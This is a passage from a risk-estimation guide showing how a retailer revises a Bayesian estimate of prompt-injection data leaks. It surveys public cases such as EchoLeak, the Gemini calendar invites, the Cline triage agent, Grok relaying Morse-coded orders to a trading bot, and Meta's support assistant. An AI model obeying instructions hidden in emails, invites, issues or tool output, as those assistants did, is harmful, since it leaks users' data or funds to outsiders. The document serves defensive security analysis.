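The retailer from the earlier examples will keep learning about prompt injection from its own logs, other companies and the news. To use this information, it needs a written estimate and a rule for revising it. The estimate in this example, including its dates, is invented. Its frequency replaces the earlier figure of two leaks a year, which illustrated multiplying attempts by their success rate.

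### The first version

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Event | An outsider hides instructions in text that the customer-service assistant reads, the assistant follows them, and customers' personal data reaches someone with no right to it |
| Not counted | Tests, blocked attempts, and flaws that nobody exploited |
| Counting rule | All leaks that one attacker causes at the retailer within 30 days are one event |
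| Period | 12 months from 1 December 2026 |
| Frequency | Mean 0.2 a year, 90% range 0.04 to 0.47 |
| Chance of at least one event | 17% |
| Loss per event | Median $150,000, mean $580,000, 90% range $10,000 to $2.25 million |
| Reasons | The assistant reads email from strangers and can look up 40,000 customers. A filter blocks known injections, and no leak has come to light so far |
| Reference figure | Verizon's 2026 edition: median claim of $96,000 for US companies with revenue of $25 million to $250 million |
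| Author and date | Head of security with two outside specialists, 1 December 2026 |

The record defines the event in advance because people deciding a year later whether it happened may have an interest in one answer. It also lists the reasons behind the estimate, since any one of them can stop being true. If the supplier removes the filter, a reviewer can see that the estimate assumed one.

The retailer also lists what would trigger a review:

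- an incident that fits the definition, at the retailer or a similar company
- a new edition of the reference figure
- twice as many injection attempts in the logs as in the previous quarter
- a new model, new permissions or a new attack method
- 1 December each year, whether or not anything has happened

At each review, the company adds a line to a log with the new values, the date and the reason, and leaves the old lines unchanged. If someone overwrites an estimate, the company can no longer score it, and people tend to remember having expected whatever happened.

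### Adding evidence to the experts' judgement

The retailer doesn't know the true yearly frequency, λ, so it describes its belief with a gamma distribution. This is a curve over positive numbers with two settings, a shape a and a rate b, and its mean is a/b. The experts' judgement corresponds to a shape of 2 and a rate of 10 company-years. Roughly speaking, they are as sure as someone who has seen two events in ten company-years. The height of the curve at each λ is proportional to

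λ^(a − 1) × e^(−bλ)

If events follow a Poisson distribution, the chance of seeing k of them in n company-years is proportional to λ^k × e^(−nλ). Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions:

λ^(a + k − 1) × e^(−(b + n)λ)

The result is another gamma distribution, so the whole update consists of two additions. The analyst adds the number of incidents to the shape and the number of company-years to the rate. Averaging over the curve gives the chance of at least one event in the next year:

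P(at least one) = 1 − (b / (b + 1))^a

For the first version this is 1 − (10/11)², or 17%. The log then develops as follows.

| Date | New information | Shape | Rate | Mean | 90% range | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Dec 2026 | Expert judgement | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.47 | 17% |
| 1 Dec 2027 | One year without an incident | 2 | 11 | 0.18 | 0.03 to 0.43 | 16% |
| 15 Jan 2028 | Three incidents at 39 similar retailers in the same year | 5 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.18 | 9% |
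| 1 Feb 2028 | Signs that companies report only half of incidents | 5 | 30 | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.31 | 15% |

The quiet year counts for less than a manager might expect, because it would be almost as likely at a true frequency of 0.2 as at 0.1. Quiet years would make up 82% of the total at 0.2 and 90% at 0.1.

The other retailers bring the total to 40 company-years, which is enough to matter. The new mean is a weighted average of the experts' mean and the observed frequency, and the experts' weight is b / (b + n). That weight starts at 100%, falls to 91% after one company-year and to 50% after ten, and is 20% after forty:

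0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × (3/40) = 0.10

The weight given to the experts' opinion shrinks as records accumulate, unlike OWASP's fixed 75% for votes. How fast it shrinks is still a judgement. Experts who were much surer of the same mean might have chosen a shape of 20 and a rate of 100, and the same three incidents would then have left the mean at 0.16. A practical way to choose the rate is to ask the experts how many company-years of records they would weigh equally with their own opinion.

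The analyst should also check whether the evidence contradicts the experts, because the formula will average the two even if they are incompatible. The experts' mean implied eight incidents in 40 company-years. Their distribution gave a 26% chance of three or fewer, so the three observed are not very surprising. It gave less than a 1% chance of 30 or more, so if 30 had occurred, the analyst should have looked for a mistake in the experts' reasoning or in the count before accepting the average.

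The three incidents may also not be independent. If one criminal group attacked all three retailers through the same supplier's assistant, the mean is still a fair estimate, but the range should be wider because the evidence is closer to one observation than to three.

### Correcting for incidents that nobody reports

If companies report only a share r of their incidents, n company-years produce as many reports as r × n fully observed ones would, so the analyst adds r × n to the rate instead of n. If r is one half, the 40 company-years count as 20, the rate is 30 and the mean rises to 0.17. If r is one quarter, the mean is 0.25 and the chance of an event is 22%.

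The correction covers the retailer's own year too, since a leak that nobody noticed would also look like a quiet year.

An analyst can't work out r from the reports alone, because three reports could come from three incidents or from twelve. In this example, the retailers' insurer compared its claims for other kinds of data leak with the industry group's list and found that the group had heard of 10 out of 20. That is reasonable evidence that r is one half, although it could be lower for injections, which are harder to notice than most leaks. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP as saying that the public count of injections "understates the risk", but the statement gives no figure for the share reported, so an analyst can't put it into the formula.

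This assumption alone can change whether the retailer buys a control. Suppose a control that would prevent these leaks costs $80,000 a year. With a mean loss of $580,000, the expected yearly loss is $58,000 on the third line of the log and $97,000 on the fourth. The retailer would reject the control in January and buy it in February, even though no new attack had occurred.

### What a clean record can rule out

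Suppliers sometimes assure customers that nobody has ever suffered a leak through their product. To see what such a record is worth, the analyst can look for the frequency at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = 3.0 / n

If no leaks are reported in n company-years, the 95% upper bound on the yearly frequency is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After one company-year without a leak, the bound is about three events a year, which rules out almost nothing. It falls to 0.075 after 40 such company-years and to 0.01 after 300. If customers notice or report only half of their leaks, the bound doubles to 6/n.

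The bound does not include expert judgement. If the retailer's experts had started from the same 0.2 and the group had then found no incidents in 40 company-years, the gamma distribution would have a mean of 0.04, with a 5% chance that the rate exceeds 0.095. A customer who hears the supplier's assurance should therefore ask how many company-years it covers and how the supplier would have found out about a leak.

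### Evidence that goes out of date

Records from 2027 describe the models, filters and criminals of that year. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) warns that a company can't solve prompt injection once and move on.

A simple way to give older evidence less weight is to halve both the shape and the rate before each yearly update. For example, a shape of 5 and a rate of 50 become 2.5 and 25. The mean stays at 0.10, but the 90% range widens from 0.04–0.18 to 0.02–0.22 because the analyst is now less confident in the estimate.

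The halving gives new evidence more weight. If the next 40 company-years brought eight incidents, the estimate would rise to 10.5 / 65, or 0.16, compared with 0.14 without the halving. But with 40 new company-years a year, the halving also keeps the effective total from exceeding 80, so the range can't become very narrow however long the retailer collects data. The fraction of one half is a choice, and an analyst with several years of counts could test which fraction would have best predicted each year's count from the earlier ones.

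When the retailer knows that its own risk has changed, it should close the record and ask the experts for a new starting estimate, because halving leaves the mean where it was. If the assistant gains permission to send email to any address, for example, hidden instructions can get data out in a new way, and earlier years without incidents are weak evidence about that risk.

A new attack method can have the same effect. Memory poisoning plants a false fact or an instruction in what an assistant remembers between conversations, and the assistant may act on it weeks later. A filter that checks each incoming message could miss this, and the harm could fall outside the counting rule's 30 days. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says researchers, not criminals, have produced most of the examples so far. The retailer should rebuild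 its estimate when it considers giving its assistant a memory.

A new model is a harder case. If the supplier replaces the model every three months and the retailer rebuilds its estimate each time, the retailer will never accumulate any evidence and will always depend on the experts. A reasonable compromise is to run the same test injections on the old and new models and rebuild the estimate only if the success rate changes a lot.

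### Near misses and test results

Tests help estimate the chance that an attempt succeeds, but not the number of attempts. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test at a European digital bank. The testers sent €0.02 to a customer account and wrote instructions in the payment's description field. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could deliver a convincing phishing message.

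Suppose the retailer's experts expect 2% of serious attempts to succeed, and are about as sure of this as if they had seen one success in 50 attempts. Testers then make 200 attempts and one succeeds. Adding the counts gives two successes in 250 attempts, or 0.8%. The number of tests depended on what the retailer paid for, so it doesn't show how often criminals will try. At a 0.8% success rate, 10 criminal attempts a year would cause an average of 0.08 leaks a year, and 500 would cause four.

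The analyst can still use tests to revise the gamma estimate when a defence changes. If a new filter halves the success rate in tests, the analyst can halve the mean from 5/30 to 5/60 by doubling the gamma's rate parameter from 30 to 60. Criminals may adapt to the filter in ways the testers didn't, which is a reason to widen the range as well.

A near miss is a real attack that some defence stopped. It shows how far the attacker got and which defence held, and it proves that at least one person tried. It doesn't show how many others tried unless the company logs every attempt and can tell attempts apart, which can be hard. Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026) describes an attacker whose AI agent sent the search company Perplexity about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, all of which Perplexity's defences blocked. A company could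 log those requests as 48,000 attempts or as one. This case falls outside the retailer's estimate because the attacker used AI to attack ordinary servers and did not inject instructions into an assistant.

The best public evidence on attempts comes from Google, which searched an archive of two to three billion web pages a month for hidden instructions to AI systems. Most of the first matches were harmless, such as articles that explain prompt injection, so Google had a language model sort them and people check the results. A retailer that counts suspicious phrases in its email would also pick up many harmless messages.

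Among the real injections, Google found many pranks and attempts to promote a business. Only a small number aimed to steal data, and those were crude. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. At that rate, they would triple in a year. The retailer shouldn't triple its estimate, because the scan covered public pages and not email, and most of the attempts it counted were of low quality. But the rise is a good reason for the retailer to check its own logs. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) gives another reason, reporting that criminals are developing tools for such attacks. Ready-made tools could quickly increase the number of attempts.

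### Revising the loss

The estimate is easiest to revise when a new edition of the reference figure comes out. Suppose Verizon's next median for companies of this size is 10% higher. If the insurers, size bands and claim types are the same, the analyst can raise the retailer's median by 10%, to $165,000. If the study has added a new group of insurers, part of the rise may come from that change, so the analyst should log the new edition without adopting the full increase.

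The first real loss needs more care. Suppose a leak costs the retailer $3 million, twenty times the median. Under the earlier range, a loss that large had a 3.4% chance. The analyst can decide how many past losses the old range should count as, here 19, and add the new one as the twentieth. This is a middle course between keeping the old range because the loss was bad luck and making $3 million the new typical loss.

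For a lognormal distribution, the analyst works with logarithms. Write m for the log of the median, σ for the spread of the logs, x for the log of the new loss and N for the number of losses the old range is worth:

new m = (N × m + x) / (N + 1)

new σ² = (N × σ² + (x − m)² × N / (N + 1)) / (N + 1)

| | Before | After the $3 million loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $150,000 | $174,000 | +16% |
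| Mean | $580,000 | $780,000 | +34% |
| 95th percentile | $2.25 million | $3.0 million | +34% |
| 99th percentile | $6.9 million | $9.8 million | +42% |

A single large loss moves the tail more than the median. Half of all losses should be above the median anyway, so one such loss is weak evidence about the size of ordinary losses. It is much stronger evidence that very large losses are more common than the analyst thought. A first loss of exactly $150,000 would have left the median unchanged and lowered the 95th percentile to about $2.1 million.

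The leak also counts as an event, so the analyst adds one to the shape parameter and the year's exposure to the rate parameter. The loss figure should stay provisional until the lawsuits end.

### Sorting the documented cases

The retailer can test its event definition on reports of prompt injection from 2025 and 2026, many of which are demonstrations.

The best known is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an outsider extract a company's data by sending one email, without anyone clicking on anything. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes what attackers could have done, although its headline suggests that thefts took place. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The flaw was in a real product, but no victims are known. GCVE's vulnerability register entry, *CVE-2025-32711*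 (2025), lists exploitation as "none", but an official made that assessment three days after the flaw became public, so it can't rule out later or undiscovered attacks.

Other reports follow the same pattern. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) describes how researchers hid instructions in a calendar invitation and got Gemini to copy a user's private meetings into an event that the sender could often see. Google fixed the flaw after the researchers disclosed it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) called a similar weakness in the email assistant Superhuman a "high priority incident", though his post mentions no victim. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, covers four research teams that broke AI agents within ten days, but the headline refers to "four July attacks", so an analyst who counted headlines would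 have added four incidents in one month.

The log needs a category for flaws that may or may not have been exploited, because recording either "incident" or "no incident" would be a guess. For example, researchers at the security company Check Point found that a single malicious prompt could make ChatGPT send a user's messages and files to an outside server. OpenAI fixed the flaw in February 2026, but according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt*, it is unknown whether anyone had exploited it.

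**Cline.** A demonstration can also turn into an attack. Cline, which makes an AI coding assistant, had set up Claude to sort bug reports from the public and allowed it to run commands. In *Clinejection*, Khan explains how an outsider could use this to steal the credentials for releasing Cline's software. Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026. In *Post-mortem*, Rizwan (2026) admits that the company acted only when Khan published the flaw on 9 February, and then deleted the wrong credential. On 17 February, someone used the credential that still worked to publish an altered version of the software. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, the attacker had found Khan's test code before Khan published the flaw.

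Users downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it, according to LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). It installed another AI agent, a legitimate program that the users had not asked for. Rizwan reports that nobody took user data, so this was a real attack with unauthorised access but not a theft of customers' personal data.

**Grok and Bankrbot.** On 4 May 2026, a user of the social network X asked the chatbot Grok to translate a message in Morse code. The message contained an instruction to a trading bot, which then transferred tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000 to a wallet the user had chosen. The attacker took money rather than data.

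In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant. According to Krebs on Security (2026), they asked the assistant to link someone else's account to a new email address, and it sent a password reset code to that address. The attackers admitted that the method failed on accounts with a second login step. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. In its *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta calls its count for that state an upper bound because some of the people who reset passwords may have been the real owners.

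Whether this was prompt injection is debatable. Meta said in its letter that the assistant "worked properly" and blamed a bug in separate code that should have checked the email address. Willison (2026) thought the attack hardly qualified, since the attackers simply asked the assistant for what they wanted. It doesn't count under the retailer's definition, because nobody hid any instructions. The retailer should still worry about this kind of attack, and it would be sensible to add a second record for direct requests that trick the assistant.

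In December 2026, a developer found that Alibaba Cloud's command-line tool was returning error messages with instructions for AI agents to provide the user's login name, the project's address and the agent's own instructions. The company described this as a measure against suspected abuse and promised to stop (*Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents*, The Hacker News, 2026). There is no sign that any agent complied, so this was an attempt but not an incident.

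| Case | Type | Fits the retailer's event? |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Demonstration | No |
| Gemini calendar, January 2026 | Demonstration | No |
| Superhuman, January 2026 | No known victim | No |
| Cline, February 2026 | Real attack | No, nobody took personal data |
| ChatGPT, fixed February 2026 | Unknown | Undecided |
| Bunq, April 2026 | Paid test | No |
| Instagram, April to May 2026 | Real attack | No, but close |
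| Grok and Bankrbot, May 2026 | Real attack | No, the attacker took money |
| Alibaba Cloud, December 2026 | Real attempt | No |

Three of the nine cases were real attacks with a known result, and none of the three clearly fits. A second analyst might count the Instagram case, so the total is zero or one.

To update the estimate from these cases, the analyst would also need the exposure behind them, which nobody knows. Suppose it is 20,000 company-years and the public hears of one incident in 100. The effective exposure is then 200 company-years. Starting from the experts' judgement, the mean would be 0.010 with no incidents, 0.014 with one, and 0.052 with all nine cases counted, so careless sorting could distort the result fivefold. If the public hears of only one incident in 1,000, the mean with no incidents rises from 0.010 to 0.067, about seven times as high. The unknown share of reported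 incidents therefore matters even more than the sorting.

The retailer should therefore take its counts from a group with a known number of companies, such as the industry group in the example. Anonymous reporting could help such groups learn about more incidents, but it is rare. Of the nine public collections that Bieringer and colleagues compared, only one used anonymous reports, and it had 32 entries in June 2025. Public cases are more useful for testing the definition and showing which permissions attackers abuse.

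The Instagram case also shows that recent months with no recorded incidents may have had incidents that nobody has discovered yet. The attacks began on 17 April, and Meta discovered them 44 days later, on 31 May. An analyst at Meta who reviewed the estimate on 1 May would have logged no incidents for April. If an industry group has usually heard of only half the incidents from the latest quarter, the analyst can count that quarter at half its exposure. This lowers a total of 40 company-years to 35 and raises the mean in the third line of the log from 0.10 to 0.11.

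### Common mistakes in revising

Analysts can easily count one event twice. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* covers the Grok case and links to two reports, one giving the loss as $200,000 and the other as $150,000. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) covers the same event in another collection. An analyst who merged the two collections by matching titles and amounts could keep both entries. In the retailer's third line, one duplicate would raise the mean from 0.10 to 0.12.

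The AI Incident Database can also cause the opposite error, because it groups a new case under an older one if the causes, harm and AI system are the same. This grouping suits a catalogue of the ways AI fails, but ten retailers that lost data through the same assistant might appear as one incident.

News reports about trends can also repeat the same evidence. Google and the security company Forcepoint published findings on injections hidden in web pages in the same week. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* and Freestone's (2026) *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* each covered both, so the four pieces describe only two studies. Freestone made the strongest claim, that the injections resulted in stolen data and credentials. This goes beyond what Google found, since Google's text describes attempts that would do harm "if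 successful".

Double counting can also happen less visibly, when evidence has already influenced the experts' estimate. The experts made their first estimate on 1 December 2026, when almost all the documented cases were already public, so those cases had presumably influenced the 0.2. Entering them in the formula would count them twice. An update should use only evidence the experts had not seen, which is one reason to record the date of the estimate.

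Changing the definition of an event can look like a change in risk. After the Instagram takeovers, the retailer might widen its definition to include direct requests. The count would then rise even if attackers behaved as before. To use the wider definition, the retailer would have to recount the earlier company-years under it or start a new record.

Companies also tend to revise their estimates only after bad news. Suppose the retailer has two leaks in ten years, as its experts expected. If it updates every year, the shape becomes 4 and the rate 20, so the mean stays at 0.20. If it updates only in the two years with leaks, it adds both events but only two years of exposure, and the mean rises to 4/12, or 0.33. A fixed review date gives the company a reason to count the eight years without leaks, which are also evidence.
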